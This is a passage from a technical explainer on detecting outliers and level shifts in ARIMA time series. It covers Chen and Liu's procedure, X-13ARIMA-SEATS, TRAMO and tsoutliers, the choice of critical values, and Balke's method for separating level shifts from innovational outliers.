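In Stage 1, the program tests the first event as if the series contained no others, the second after subtracting an estimate of the first, and so on. The events' test statistics are therefore not comparable, and the estimates for neighbouring events may be biased.

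Stage 2 regresses the residuals on the traces of all the listed events at once. If the event with the smallest statistic is below the critical value, the program deletes it and runs the regression again, until every remaining event is significant. This corrects the order-dependent estimates of both earlier procedures and removes spurious events, such as a second outlier that appeared only because the program got the first one wrong. Chen and Liu note that P. Burman had already considered the regression approach in 1989, when modifying the Census Bureau's detection programs.

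The program then removes the effects of the surviving events from the original series, re-estimates the ARIMA coefficients, and returns to the joint regression. It stops when the residual standard error changes by less than a set fraction, such as 0.1 per cent. In the simulations with an additive outlier of five standard deviations, the full procedure with a critical value of 3 gave an average coefficient of 0.59, almost the same as when the outlier's date and type were known.

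#### Stage 3: searching again with better coefficients

Joint estimation can delete a false event, but it can't add one that Stage 1 missed or change an event's type. Chen and Liu found that, in earlier procedures, dates and types could change between rounds of estimation.

Stage 3 therefore returns to the original series and calculates new residuals using the coefficients from Stage 2. It repeats the search and the joint regression with those coefficients held fixed. Every event in the final list has passed the same test, based on coefficients that outliers have affected much less.

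#### The variety-store series

Chen and Liu's main example is the logarithm of monthly variety-store sales from January 1967 to September 1979. Hillmer, Bell and Tiao had analysed the same series in 1983 with an older search that allowed only additive and innovational outliers. For comparison, Chen and Liu first searched for the same two types.

Stage 1 found six events, and Stage 2 deleted two of them. The search in Stage 3 found nine, of which the joint regression kept six. The older procedure also found nine, but had no way to eliminate the weaker ones. It estimated the model's seasonal coefficient at 0.89, while the new procedure estimated it at 0.62.

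Three of the remaining six events were innovational outliers in April, May and June 1976, all negative. That is a strange pattern for random shocks, and it disappeared when Chen and Liu added level shifts and temporary changes to the search. The procedure then found only three events in the whole series:

| Date | Type | Effect on sales | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1970 | Temporary change | Initial rise of about 10 per cent | 5.19 |
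| December 1974 | Additive outlier | Fall of about 8 per cent | −4.36 |
| April 1976 | Level shift | Lasting fall of about 16 per cent | −10.20 |

The estimated standard deviation of the shocks was a tenth lower than in the six-event model, and the seasonal coefficient moved to 0.71. Much of the improvement in this example therefore comes from including the right types of event. Without level shifts, even the three-stage procedure treated one drop in sales as three separate outliers.

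Chen and Liu then fitted an intervention model with the three events at the dates they had found. Its ARIMA coefficients differed from those of their procedure by less than 1 per cent. This confirms that the step-by-step calculation approximates a full joint fit well. The agreement is not independent evidence that the events happened, because the dates came from the same data.

### How current software carries out the search

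Statistical agencies mostly run the search as part of seasonal adjustment, where an undetected outlier would distort the estimated seasonal pattern. Seasonal adjustment programs differ in how they add events, how often they re-estimate the model and how they remove weak events.

| | X-13ARIMA-SEATS | TRAMO in JDemetra+ | tsoutliers in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the usual search | AO, LS | AO, LS, TC | AO, LS, TC |
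| Events added at a time | One | One | All above the critical value |
| Model re-estimated | After each addition | After a round of additions | After a round of additions |
| Check on weak events | Deletes one at a time | Joint regression | Deletes all weak events together, or tests them in order of strength |

#### X-13ARIMA-SEATS

The U.S. Census Bureau's *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Reference Manual* (2017) compares the program's search to stepwise regression, which adds explanatory variables to a model one at a time. The candidates are a pulse and a step for almost every date, plus a decaying variable if the user wants to include temporary changes. While testing the candidates, the program holds the ARIMA coefficients fixed and estimates σ as 1.48 times the MAD.

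When the program finds an event, it adds a variable for it to the model instead of subtracting a fixed estimate from the residuals, so the event's estimated size can change during later tests. The default method, *addone*, re-estimates the whole model after each addition. An alternative, *addall*, adds a set of significant events before re-estimating, which saves time but makes neighbouring events more likely to enter the model together.

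McDonald-Johnson and Hood's *Outlier Selection for RegARIMA Models* describes the add-then-delete routine in X-12-ARIMA, the program's predecessor. When the routine finds no more events to add, it removes the event with the smallest statistic if that statistic is below the critical value, re-estimates the model, and repeats. It uses a robust estimate of σ while adding events and the ordinary estimate while deleting them. By the deletion stage, the model includes the large outliers, so they no longer inflate the ordinary estimate.

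Because of this switch, an event can pass the test for being added and then fail the test for being kept. Suppose its statistic is 4.0 when the program adds it, and the ordinary estimate of σ is 10 per cent higher than the robust one. If nothing else changes, the statistic falls to 3.6. With a critical value of 3.88, the program would delete the event.

X-13ARIMA-SEATS also lists near misses, which by default are events whose statistics fall short of the critical value by less than 0.5. A user who knows of a strike or a change in the survey on one of those dates can add the event by hand.

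Another difference concerns temporary changes. The program keeps 70 per cent of the effect from month to month, as Chen and Liu recommend, but only 0.7³, or 34 per cent, from quarter to quarter. The effect therefore fades at the same rate over a year in monthly and quarterly data. The tsoutliers package uses 0.7 by default whatever the interval, so the two programs may give different results for a temporary change in a quarterly series.

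The Census Bureau still updates X-13ARIMA-SEATS, but its old Fortran code is becoming difficult to maintain. In *SeasCen, A Python-Based Platform for Time Series Modeling and Seasonal Adjustment*, Alaoui, Bell and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for developing a new platform.

#### TRAMO and JDemetra+

TRAMO is a modelling program from the Bank of Spain, and JDemetra+ includes a version of it. According to *Linearisation with the TRAMO and RegARIMA models*, part of the JDemetra+ documentation, TRAMO extends Chen and Liu's method and an earlier one by Tsay, mainly by also choosing the ARIMA model. It alternates between choosing the model and searching for events because outliers can lead a program to choose the wrong model, and a wrong model can make ordinary observations look like outliers.

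Within each search, TRAMO holds the coefficients fixed, estimates σ from the MAD, and finds events one at a time. It then estimates all the events in one regression to reduce masking and bias. After the last round, it compares the residuals of the chosen model with those of a simple default model, and returns to the default if the chosen model is no better.

JDemetra+ also offers a version of the Census Bureau's method that follows the same logic but has different default settings and criteria for choosing a model. The two methods can select different ARIMA models for the same series, and according to the documentation, the number of outliers may depend on the model. When a user runs TRAMO's outlier search separately in R, the function *tramo_outliers* approximates the ARIMA coefficients with a faster regression method unless the user requests maximum likelihood.

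A developer's note, *Outliers detection in X13*, explains how JDemetra+ tests a candidate when the model already contains other events. Let rₜ be the part of the candidate's trace that the traces already in the model cannot reproduce. The statistic is then

τ = Σeₜrₜ / (σ√Σrₜ²)

Including a known event in the model can reveal another one that it was masking. In the earlier example with two additive outliers of size 4, if the analyst already knows about the first and includes it, rₜ for the second is 0.4, 0.8 and −0.5. The estimated effect is 4.2/1.05 = 4, which is correct, and τ is 4.10. The original search missed this outlier, with a statistic of 2.68.

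#### The R package tsoutliers

López-de-Lacalle's package follows Chen and Liu more closely in its overall structure, but its basic search accepts every date whose statistic exceeds the critical value, rather than only the date with the largest. In the example with six residuals, a critical value of 3.5 would produce a run of level shifts. When the package finds level shifts on consecutive dates, it keeps only the one with the largest statistic. If the statistics for several event types exceed the critical value on the same date, it keeps the strongest type.

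The package then removes the events' effects, searches the residuals again, and refits the ARIMA model once a round of searching is complete. By default, it can also choose a different ARIMA model at this point. López-de-Lacalle gives an example in which repeating the search on the same residuals finds nothing more, but refitting the model reveals another event.

The user can choose between two methods for the final check. The *en-masse* method fits a model with all the candidates, discards every insignificant one, and repeats. The *bottom-up* method starts with the strongest candidate and adds the others in turn, rejecting any that is insignificant or makes an earlier one insignificant. López-de-Lacalle suggests that *en-masse* may be preferable when there are several candidates. However, overlapping events, such as two level shifts a couple of months apart, can each look insignificant when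 both are in the model, even if either would be significant alone. Discarding both would lose a real shift, which is a good reason to delete one event at a time, as Chen and Liu do.

According to the manual, the package estimates σ from the "mean absolute deviation". This is probably a mistake for "median absolute deviation", since a large outlier would inflate a mean.

In López-de-Lacalle's example of euro-area fruit prices, the automatic method without events chooses a seasonal ARIMA model whose residuals fail a normality test. The search finds additive outliers in July 2001 and June 2012 and level shifts in January 2002 and September 2013. With these four events included, the method chooses a different ARIMA model, and the test no longer rejects normality. The January 2002 shift coincides with the introduction of euro notes and coins, although the search can't establish a connection.

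#### Can people do better by eye?

McDonald-Johnson and Hood tested whether analysts could improve on the automatic search. They took 206 monthly series of American imports and exports, starting in January 1989, and plotted the largest test statistic for each month. They chose the months that stood out and compared the resulting models with those from the automatic routine as new data arrived.

They concluded that the automatic routine was generally the best method, although they had expected visual selection to do better. In the first round, for example, the routine's models failed a check for leftover seasonal or weekday patterns less often than models based on visual selection. The evidence is limited because the differences had largely faded by the final round five months later, and all the methods used ARIMA models that Census Bureau staff had chosen beforehand.

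The analysts in this comparison had no information about the events beyond the statistics the program used. McDonald-Johnson and Hood consider knowledge of causes such as strikes and severe weather one of the best guides to selecting outliers. They recommend adding a variable for such an event, at least provisionally, and using the automatic search when the analyst doesn't know the series well enough to do so.

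## Choosing the critical value

The critical value largely determines how many events these searches add to the model. The program treats ordinary shocks as events if the value is too low, and leaves real events in the data to distort the model if it is too high. For ten years of monthly data, published recommendations range from 3 to 4.

### Why 1.96 is too low

With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The table extends that calculation to 100 tests and to higher critical values.

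| Critical value | False-alarm rate of one test | Chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 3.0 | 0.27% | 24% |
| 3.5 | 0.047% | 4.5% |
| 4.0 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

With a critical value of 1.96, the search would detect about five events in a typical series that has none. This estimate assumes normally distributed shocks, and a series with frequent extreme shocks needs a higher critical value.

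The tests in a real search are not independent, and the correlation between them depends on the type of event. In the AR(1) with coefficient 0.5, the statistics for innovational outliers at neighbouring dates are uncorrelated, and those for additive outliers have a correlation of −0.4. For level shifts, the correlation is 0.95 if 50 observations follow the date, because tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same residuals. A hundred tests for level shifts therefore give far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a false alarm.

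Chen and Liu measured the effect by simulating series without any events and recording the largest statistic in each. They simulated 500 series for each combination of eleven models and four lengths. For innovational outliers, the value that only 5 per cent of series exceeded rose from about 3.4 with 50 observations to 4.0 with 1,000, close to the 3.3 and 4.05 that independent tests would give. For level shifts, in models that do not difference the series, it was only 2.3 to 3.4. In such models, a single critical value for all types is therefore stricter on level shifts than on other events.

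### The default in X-13ARIMA-SEATS

The U.S. Census Bureau's program sets its default from the number of observations it searches:

| Observations searched | Default critical value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 12 | 3.16 |
| 24 | 3.42 |
| 48 | 3.63 |
| 96 | 3.80 |
| 120 | 3.85 |
| 144 | 3.89 |
| 240 | 3.99 |
| 360 | 4.07 |

SAS's *X13 Procedure*, a manual page updated in June 2025, lists the same values for its version of the program. It also warns that automatic ARIMA model selection may lower the critical value if it finds no acceptable model, so the user should check the output for the value actually used.

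The defaults come from a formula that Greta Ljung published in 1993 for the largest of n test statistics. As given by Monsell, in *R/set_critical_value.r*, it is

C = a − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2a) + x/a

where a = √(2 ln n) and x = −ln(−½ ln q). The first two terms approximate the size that the largest of n normal values usually reaches. The last term adds a safety margin, which depends on q, the intended probability that a series without events produces no false alarm. For n = 100, a is 3.03 and the first two terms come to 2.37. At the default significance level of 5 per cent, the code sets q to 0.975, so x is 4.38 and the margin is 1.44. The critical value is 3.81.

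Ljung's formula is an approximation for long series and fails for very short ones. For two observations it gives 3.98, which is higher than its value for 100. X-13ARIMA-SEATS therefore fits a curve through the exact value for two independent tests, 2.24, and Ljung's values for 100 and 200 observations, according to Debian's copy of the program's source file *setcv.f*.

The default critical value of 3.81 for n = 100 is stricter than its 5 per cent label suggests. With 100 independent tests, a critical value of 3.47 gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, while 3.81 gives a 1.4 per cent chance. Part of the difference comes from setting q to 0.975 instead of 0.95, which would make sense if the program is meant to split the 5 per cent between additive outliers and level shifts. The rest comes from the approximation, which is still somewhat too high at n = 100.

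A somewhat stricter critical value is useful because the program has to estimate σ. If its estimate is 10 per cent too low, every statistic is 11 per cent too high, and a critical value of 3.81 works like one of 3.43. The chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent tests is then about 6 per cent.

The default critical value is lower when the user searches a shorter stretch of data. This is reasonable for a single search but misleading for searches repeated routinely, because the tests add up across runs. An analyst who tests only the newest month, every month, at 1.96 will flag about six ordinary months in ten years.

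### What the search finds and misses

As well as raising false alarms, a procedure can miss a real event. To measure how often this happens, Chen and Liu put a single event at the 40th of 100 observations and ran their full procedure with six critical values, on 500 series for each case. They counted a detection as correct only if the procedure got both the date and the type right. The table gives their results for an AR(1) with coefficient 0.6. Event sizes are in standard deviations of a random shock (σ).

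| Event | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier, 3σ | 89% | 83% | 75% | 64% | 54% | 40% |
| Additive outlier, 4σ | 99% | 97% | 96% | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| Additive outlier, 5σ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Level shift, 3σ | 69% | 55% | 36% | 22% | 10% | 4% |
| Level shift, 4σ | 93% | 87% | 77% | 62% | 48% | 33% |
| Level shift, 5σ | 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% | 82% | 71% |
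| False detections per series with a 3σ additive outlier | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For additive outliers, a critical value of 3 looks like a good compromise. Raising it from 2.25 to 3 cuts false detections from 4.2 to 0.3 per series. Raising it further to 3.5 avoids only another 0.2 false detections per series, but lowers the detection rate for a 3σ outlier from 64 to 40 per cent. Chen and Liu recommend 3 for series of 100 to 200 observations, 2.5 to 2.9 for shorter series, and more than 3 for longer ones.

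However, their summary is too favourable to the procedure. They write that with critical values of 2.75 and 3, it finds 50 to 60 per cent of 3σ events and 85 to 99 per cent of larger ones. Across all the models and event types in their table, the ranges are 22 to 79 per cent and 62 to 100 per cent. The lowest figure in each range is for a level shift in the AR(1) model.

#### Why small level shifts are hard to find

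These misses are surprising because a level shift affects 61 of the 100 observations. If the program were given the true coefficient and the old mean, the trace would be 1 followed by sixty values of 0.4, and a 3σ shift would have an expected statistic of 3 × √(1 + 60 × 0.16) = 9.8, far above any of the critical values.

But the program starts by fitting a model without the shift. The estimated mean lies between the two levels, 1.83 above the old one and 1.17 below the new one. The series also spends long stretches on one side of this mean, which looks like strong dependence on past values, so the estimated coefficient averages 0.81 instead of 0.6. The trace is now 1 followed by values of 0.19, and the expected residuals after the shift are 2.65 and then about 0.22. With the inflated σ̂ of 1.2, the statistic is about 2.4, which is why a critical value of 3 misses most of these shifts.

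Level shifts are easier to find in an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, which works with changes in the series and so has no fixed mean for a shift to distort. With a critical value of 3, the test finds 66 per cent of 3σ shifts in this model, compared with 62 per cent for additive outliers.

Lowering the critical value doesn't always help. In a first-order moving-average model, where each value depends on the current random shock and the previous one, the procedure finds about three-quarters of 5σ shifts at almost any of the six critical values. Chen and Liu found that the estimated coefficient, whose true value was 0.6, was near 0.5 when the procedure detected the shift and near −0.4 when it did not. When the first fit is that far off, the analyst needs a better starting model.

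#### What the errors do to a forecast

A low critical value also makes forecasts look more precise than they are. In the AR(1) series with a 3σ additive outlier, the true standard deviation of the shocks is 1. At a critical value of 2.25, the average estimate is 0.74, because the procedure removes some of the largest ordinary shocks. A one-step prediction interval based on that estimate would contain about 85 per cent of future values instead of the intended 95 per cent. At a critical value of 3, the average estimate is 0.97, almost the same as when the outlier's date and type are known.

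Missing a level shift mainly distorts the AR(1) coefficient. At a critical value of 3, the coefficient still averages 0.76 for series with a 3σ shift. A model with that coefficient returns too slowly to its mean after an ordinary shock, and the mean is a blend of the old and new levels.

### Choosing between 3 and the default

Chen and Liu's critical value of 3 and the Census Bureau's 3.85 differ partly because they serve different purposes. A statistical agency that searches 200 series, with an average of 0.3 false detections in each, would put about 60 spurious events into its models, more than its staff can investigate, whereas an analyst with one series can look into every flagged date. The Census Bureau's manual says that the choice takes judgement and experience. It cites earlier simulations by Chang, Tiao and Chen, who recommended 3 for high sensitivity to additive outliers, 3.5 for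 medium and 4 for low.

McDonald-Johnson and Hood experimented with 206 real series of American imports and exports. In the first round, the series covered 140 months and the default critical value was 3.877. They tried choosing individual events by eye, and also chose a separate critical value for each series, with a minimum of 3, by looking at where the statistics began to stand out. They also tried adding events by eye after the automatic search, and using a model with no events.

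In 48 of the series, no method ever found an event. The table shows how many of the other 158 models failed two checks on the residuals, one for leftover seasonal patterns and one for correlation between residuals (the Ljung-Box test).

| Method | Seasonal check, first round | Seasonal check, final round | Ljung-Box, first round | Ljung-Box, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, default value | 12 | 21 | 6 | 5 |
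| Automatic, value chosen by eye | 20 | 28 | 10 | 6 |
| Events chosen by eye | 17 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Automatic, then by eye | 15 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| No events | 21 | 25 | 14 | 16 |

The default critical value has the fewest failures in every column, though it never beats the value chosen by eye by more than eight series. The result is still a reason not to tailor the critical value to a chart. Among the 122 series where the selection methods disagreed, 32 of the models with events chosen by eye also contained at least one event that fell short of the critical value in the final round, compared with one model from the default search.

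The comparison of forecasts was inconclusive. McDonald-Johnson and Hood compared the default search with a combined method, which added events by eye afterwards. They plotted the running difference between the two models' squared forecast errors and judged whether it kept rising or falling. In the first round, they preferred the default for 14 series and the combined method for 22, and could not decide on 19. When they also counted the close calls as undecided, the counts fell to 10 and 11. In the final round, the counts were 13 and 17, with 19 undecided, and the difference was not significant.

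In most of the series where these two methods differed, the default search had found nothing and the analysts had added weaker events. Adding those events did not clearly improve or harm the forecasts, so an analyst who cares only about forecasts has little reason to spend long deciding whether to include a borderline additive outlier from years ago.

### A working rule

The analyst can sensibly start with the default critical value for the number of dates searched, such as 3.85 for ten years of monthly data, then repeat the whole search at 3.5 and at 3, refitting the model each time and noting the date, type and size of every event. Chen and Liu also advise trying more than one critical value, and suggest repeating the search on parts of the series, which may reveal changes that fit none of the four types. The program's list of near misses is useful but can't replace the reruns, because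 adding one event changes the statistics of the others.

An event that keeps the same date and type in all three runs belongs in the model. One that appears only at 3.5 or 3 needs support from outside the data, such as a strike or a change in the survey at that date. If an event changes its date or type between runs, the analyst should check the ARIMA model before accepting any version of it.

McDonald-Johnson and Hood describe a finer version of this procedure, which lowers the critical value by 0.1 at a time until the search finds too many events, then goes back one step. They had seen it improve some models but thought it took too much time. A short script can now run the steps, but the analyst still has to judge how many events are too many. If the number of events jumps and σ̂ falls steeply, the search has probably begun to remove ordinary shocks.

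If the model doesn't difference the series, it makes sense to use a lower critical value for level shifts alone, perhaps 3 or slightly less, and keep the default for additive outliers. Both X-13ARIMA-SEATS and the SAS version accept a separate critical value for each outlier type.

Finally, the analyst should compute a forecast from each run. If the forecasts differ by much less than the width of the prediction interval, the choice of critical value hardly matters for that series. If they differ by more, the analyst should find out which event causes the difference and report the forecasts with and without it.

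## Telling a level shift from a random shock

A search can date an event correctly but misclassify it. The most harmful mistake is to treat a level shift as an innovational outlier, because the model then forecasts a return to the old level even though the shift is permanent. Whether the data are enough to distinguish the two depends on the baseline model.

### Why the answer depends on the baseline

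In a random walk, the best prediction is the last observation, so the filter that turns the series into residuals is π(B) = 1 − B. A level shift then affects the residuals through π(B)/(1 − B) = 1, which is also the effect of an innovational outlier in every model. Both produce one large residual followed by ordinary ones. Their test statistics are equal at every date, and no test can tell the two types apart.

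If a random walk jumps from 10 to 14, the forecast is 14 whether the jump is treated as a level shift or a random shock, but the prediction interval differs. Suppose 99 of 100 changes have a standard deviation of 1 and the other is a jump of 5. Treating the jump as a random shock raises the estimate of σ from 1 to 1.11, which makes the interval 11 per cent wider. The wider interval is sensible if similar jumps are likely to happen again, but the only evidence about that within the series is how large this jump is compared with the other changes.

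In a stationary AR(1) with coefficient φ, an innovational outlier of size 1 adds 1 to the residual when it occurs and nothing afterward, while a level shift of size 1 adds 1 and then 1 − φ in every later period. Only the later residuals can therefore distinguish the two types, and they average ω(1 − φ) after a level shift of size ω. With n later residuals, the statistic that separates the types averages ω(1 − φ)√n/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the innovations. The table shows how many later observations are needed for this average to reach 3 when the shift is 4σ.

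| Coefficient φ | Average later residual | Later observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4σ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2σ | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8σ | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.4σ | 57 |
| 0.95 | 0.2σ | 225 |
| 1 (random walk) | 0 | No number is enough |

With monthly data, 57 observations take almost five years to collect and 225 take almost nineteen. These figures also assume that the analyst knows the old mean and the coefficient exactly. The same ambiguity affects unit-root tests, which check whether random shocks have permanent effects.

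Waiting helps even less in an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, where the trace of a level shift is 1, θ, θ² and so on, which soon approaches zero. With θ = 0.6, the statistic that separates a 4σ shift from a random shock averages at most 3.0, however long the series continues.

For longer autoregressions, 1 − φ becomes 1 minus the sum of the weights on past values. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) uses this quantity to check for lasting shifts in electricity demand, such as the one in March 2020. A shift changes each day's prediction error by the size of the shift multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the weights on the days since the shift began.

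Even in a stationary series, the case for a level shift rests partly on simplicity. *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (2026) points out that more than one set of outliers could always have produced the same contaminated series. In an AR(1), an additive outlier of size h is equivalent to an innovational outlier of h followed by another of −φh. By the same reasoning, a level shift of 4 in an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 is equivalent to a random shock of 4 followed by an extra shock of 2 in every later period. A single level shift is a much better explanation than fifty separate shocks. In a random walk, either explanation needs only one event, so simplicity doesn't favor a level shift over a random shock.

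### How an unmodelled shift corrupts the baseline

In practice the analyst has to estimate φ, and an unmodelled shift makes the estimate too high. Balke works out by how much.

Let v be the variance of the ordinary series, Δ the size of the shift, and p the share of the sample before it. The estimated mean lies between the two levels. Before the shift, the series is on average (1 − p)Δ from this mean, and afterwards it is pΔ from it on the other side. The average squared distance due to the shift is

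m = p(1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p)p²Δ² = p(1 − p)Δ²

Least squares estimates φ by dividing the average product of neighbouring values by the average squared value, with all values measured from the mean. Ordinary fluctuations contribute φv to the product and v to the square. The shift contributes m to both, because neighbouring values lie on the same side of the mean everywhere except at the shift itself. In a long series the estimate therefore tends to

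(φv + m)/(v + m)

With φ = 0, v = 1 and a shift of 5 in the middle of the sample, m is 25 × 0.25 = 6.25. The estimate then tends to 6.25/7.25 = 0.86, so a series of unrelated values looks strongly persistent. The table gives Balke's limits for other mid-sample shifts, again with v = 1.

| Size of shift | True φ = 0 | True φ = 0.4 | True φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
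| 3 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The formula also works well in samples of ordinary length. For the 3σ shift in Chen and Liu's AR(1) simulations, it gives 0.83, close to the average estimate of 0.81.

As a level shift grows, the estimated autoregressive coefficient approaches 1 and the fitted model resembles a random walk. A random walk is the only baseline in which a level shift and a random shock are indistinguishable, so a large shift removes much of the evidence that would identify it.

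In the series with φ = 0, the level shifts by 5 after the 50th of 100 observations. With the true coefficient and the old mean, the residuals after the shift would average 5 in every period, and the level-shift statistic would average about 35. With a coefficient of 0.86 and the blended mean, the residual averages 4.7 at the shift and only 0.3 afterwards, which is almost exactly the pattern one large random shock would produce. Balke's formulas give an expected statistic of about 3.7 for a level shift and 3.4 for an innovational outlier. Both are below 3.81, the Census Bureau's default critical value for 100 observations, even though the shift is five times the standard deviation of the series.

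Standard diagnostics can make a level shift look like autocorrelation. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) finds that the Box-Pierce test, a predecessor of the Ljung-Box test, rejects too often when the mean shifts, even if the noise is independent. An analyst who responds by adding autoregressive terms makes the shift harder to see.

Choosing between models by an overall score can also miss level shifts. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) combines a measure of misfit with a penalty for each parameter, and lower values are better. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives an example with three equally spaced shifts in an AR(1) whose true coefficient is 0.7. A model with the shifts estimates the coefficient at 0.689. A model without them estimates it at 0.751 and has a slightly lower BIC, so an analyst who relied on the score would conclude that the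 level had never changed.

### Two ways to start a search

Balke tested how much this matters by simulating 100 series of 100 observations for each combination of coefficient and shift size, with the shift halfway through. The test compared two searches, using a critical value of 3. The first was Tsay's procedure, which starts from a fitted AR(1). The second started from white noise, a model in which values are unrelated, so it removed only the mean before first looking for events. It fitted an AR(1) from the second round on.

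The table shows how many of 100 series had each result. A false shift is a level shift reported more than five periods from the true date.

| Shift | φ | Fitted start: level shift at the right date | Fitted start: innovational outlier at the right date | White-noise start: level shift at the right date | White-noise start: false shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 41 | 1 | 70 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 16 | 34 | 64 | 87 |
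| 3 | 0 | 53 | 1 | 93 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 24 | 65 | 92 | 87 |
| 5 | 0 | 47 | 31 | 100 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6 | 94 | 100 | 86 |

With φ = 0.8 and a shift of 5, the fitted start identified the level shift in 6 series and misclassified it as an innovational outlier in 94. Balke kept the variance of the series at 1, so with φ = 0.8 the random shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the shift is more than eight times that. The fitted start identified a shift of 3 more often, in 24 series, because a smaller shift inflates the estimated coefficient less.

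The timing of the shift also matters. Balke calculates that when the shift comes a quarter of the way through the sample, the expected statistic for an innovational outlier is often higher than the one for a level shift. More data after the shift would not necessarily help, because those data are also used to estimate the distorted coefficient.

A search that starts from white noise avoids the inflated coefficient, and it found the shift of 5 every time. But it also found false shifts in 86 of the series with φ = 0.8. When values depend strongly on earlier ones, the series stays above its mean for a while and then below it, and these spells look like level shifts under a white-noise model. By Balke's large-sample formula, when there is no shift, the level-shift statistic in the middle of such a series has a standard deviation of about 2.9 instead of 1, so a critical value of 3 is only about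 one standard deviation from zero.

The two starts produce errors of opposite sign in the final coefficients. For a true value of 0.8 and a shift of 5, the estimate averaged 0.95 with the fitted start and 0.69 with the white-noise start, where the false shifts absorbed some of the real persistence. The white-noise start also cannot distinguish additive from innovational outliers in the first round, because the two look the same in a model with no autoregressive terms.

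### Combining the searches

Balke's remedy, which Balke published in its final form in 1993, is to run both searches and let a joint model choose between their results. The analyst

1. puts every event from either search into one intervention model, with enough ARMA terms to cover the baselines of both;
2. deletes weak events one at a time, as in Chen and Liu's procedure, until every remaining event has a t-statistic of at least 3;
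3. removes ARMA terms with t-statistics below 1;
4. checks whether the surviving events match known historical ones.

This works because the true level shift and the inflated coefficient are alternative explanations of the same pattern. Once the model includes the shift, the coefficient can fall to its proper value, and the data no longer support the false events.

One of Balke's test series has a coefficient of 0.8, shocks with a standard deviation of 0.6, a level shift of −3.1 in period 28 and an innovational outlier of −4.1 in period 31. The fitted start misclassified the level shift as an innovational outlier. It also found innovational outliers in periods 31 and 87, a level shift in period 59 and an additive outlier in period 96. The white-noise start found the level shift in period 28, but it also found level shifts in periods 30 and 31, an additive outlier in period 31, and innovational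 outliers in periods 28, 32 and 87.

In the combined model, the additive outlier in period 31 was −3.26 and the innovational outlier in period 32 was −2.60. Multiplying −3.26 by the estimated coefficient of 0.75 gives −2.45, which is close to −2.60, so the pair is nearly equivalent to a single innovational outlier in period 31. Balke replaced the pair with that single outlier, which also improved the fit. Balke then deleted the innovational outlier in period 28 and the level shifts in periods 31, 30 and 59, in that order. During these deletions, the t-statistic of the true level shift went from about −1 to −11.

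The final model included both real events, and its coefficient was 0.75, compared with 0.94 from the fitted start alone. It also kept two false events, in periods 87 and 96. Their t-statistics were −3.6 and −3.1, so the default critical value of 3.8 would have excluded both.

This series was one of 24 that a colleague had randomised so that Balke would not know what they contained. Adding the white-noise search improved the final model in eight of them, all of which had a level shift, and introduced a false event in two.

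A larger experiment used 100 series for each coefficient, with the number, dates and sizes of the events drawn at random. The table compares Tsay's procedure with the combined one.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shifts correctly identified: Tsay | 31% | 36% | 40% |
| Level shifts correctly identified: combined | 69% | 77% | 66% |
| Level shifts given the wrong type: Tsay | 35% | 45% | 57% |
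| Level shifts given the wrong type: combined | 14% | 7% | 29% |
| Reported level shifts with no event nearby: Tsay | 8% | 10% | 20% |
| Reported level shifts with no event nearby: combined | 4% | 5% | 22% |

The combined procedure identifies far more of the real shifts, and the shifts it reports are about as likely to be real as those Tsay's procedure reports. The drawback is small. At φ = 0.4, for instance, the share of innovational outliers identified correctly fell from 52 to 45 per cent. But at φ = 0.8, about a fifth of the level shifts that either procedure reports are spurious, which is a good reason to take Balke's final historical check seriously.

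Balke's experiments contain only permanent shifts, although Tsay's procedure also allows for transient ones. *Detection of outliers and level shifts in time series* (2000) tested both procedures on simulated series with transient level changes. It concludes that some of the misidentification Balke reported may come from leaving transient changes out of the model. Even with them included, Balke's procedure detected changes in the process better than Tsay's.

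### Protecting the coefficient directly

Another approach, used in *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021), is to estimate the coefficient from period-to-period changes so that a shift barely affects the estimate. A level shift affects all later values of a series but only one of its changes, where it appears as an outlier that the analyst can remove.

In an AR(1), the correlation between neighbouring changes is −(1 − φ)/2, so φ can be estimated from that correlation. For 100 observations with φ = 0 and a shift of 5, this gives an estimate of about 0.1, while estimating φ from the levels gives 0.86. Dropping the one unusually large change brings the change-based estimate close to zero.

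In *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean*, Chakar, Lebarbier and colleagues (2014) also first compute a robust estimate of the AR(1) coefficient, then hold it fixed while they search for shifts. They prove that in long series the resulting shift estimates behave as well as they would with independent data.

An analyst can also leave innovational outliers out of the search, as most default settings in JDemetra+ do. A level shift then can't be mislabeled as one. But the analyst still needs a sound baseline, because the wrong coefficient weakens the level-shift statistic. In the example with φ = 0 and a shift of 5, the search would on average miss the shift.

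#### A shift next to an additive outlier

A second event close to the shift can cause the same confusion even when the coefficient is right. Suppose the AR(1) with mean 10, coefficient 0.5 and σ = 1 is at 10 and then takes the values 18, 14, 14, 14 and 14. The simplest explanation is a level shift of 4 with an additive outlier of 4 in its first period. This could happen if a new tax rule permanently raised a monthly figure and a backlog of claims arrived in the first month.

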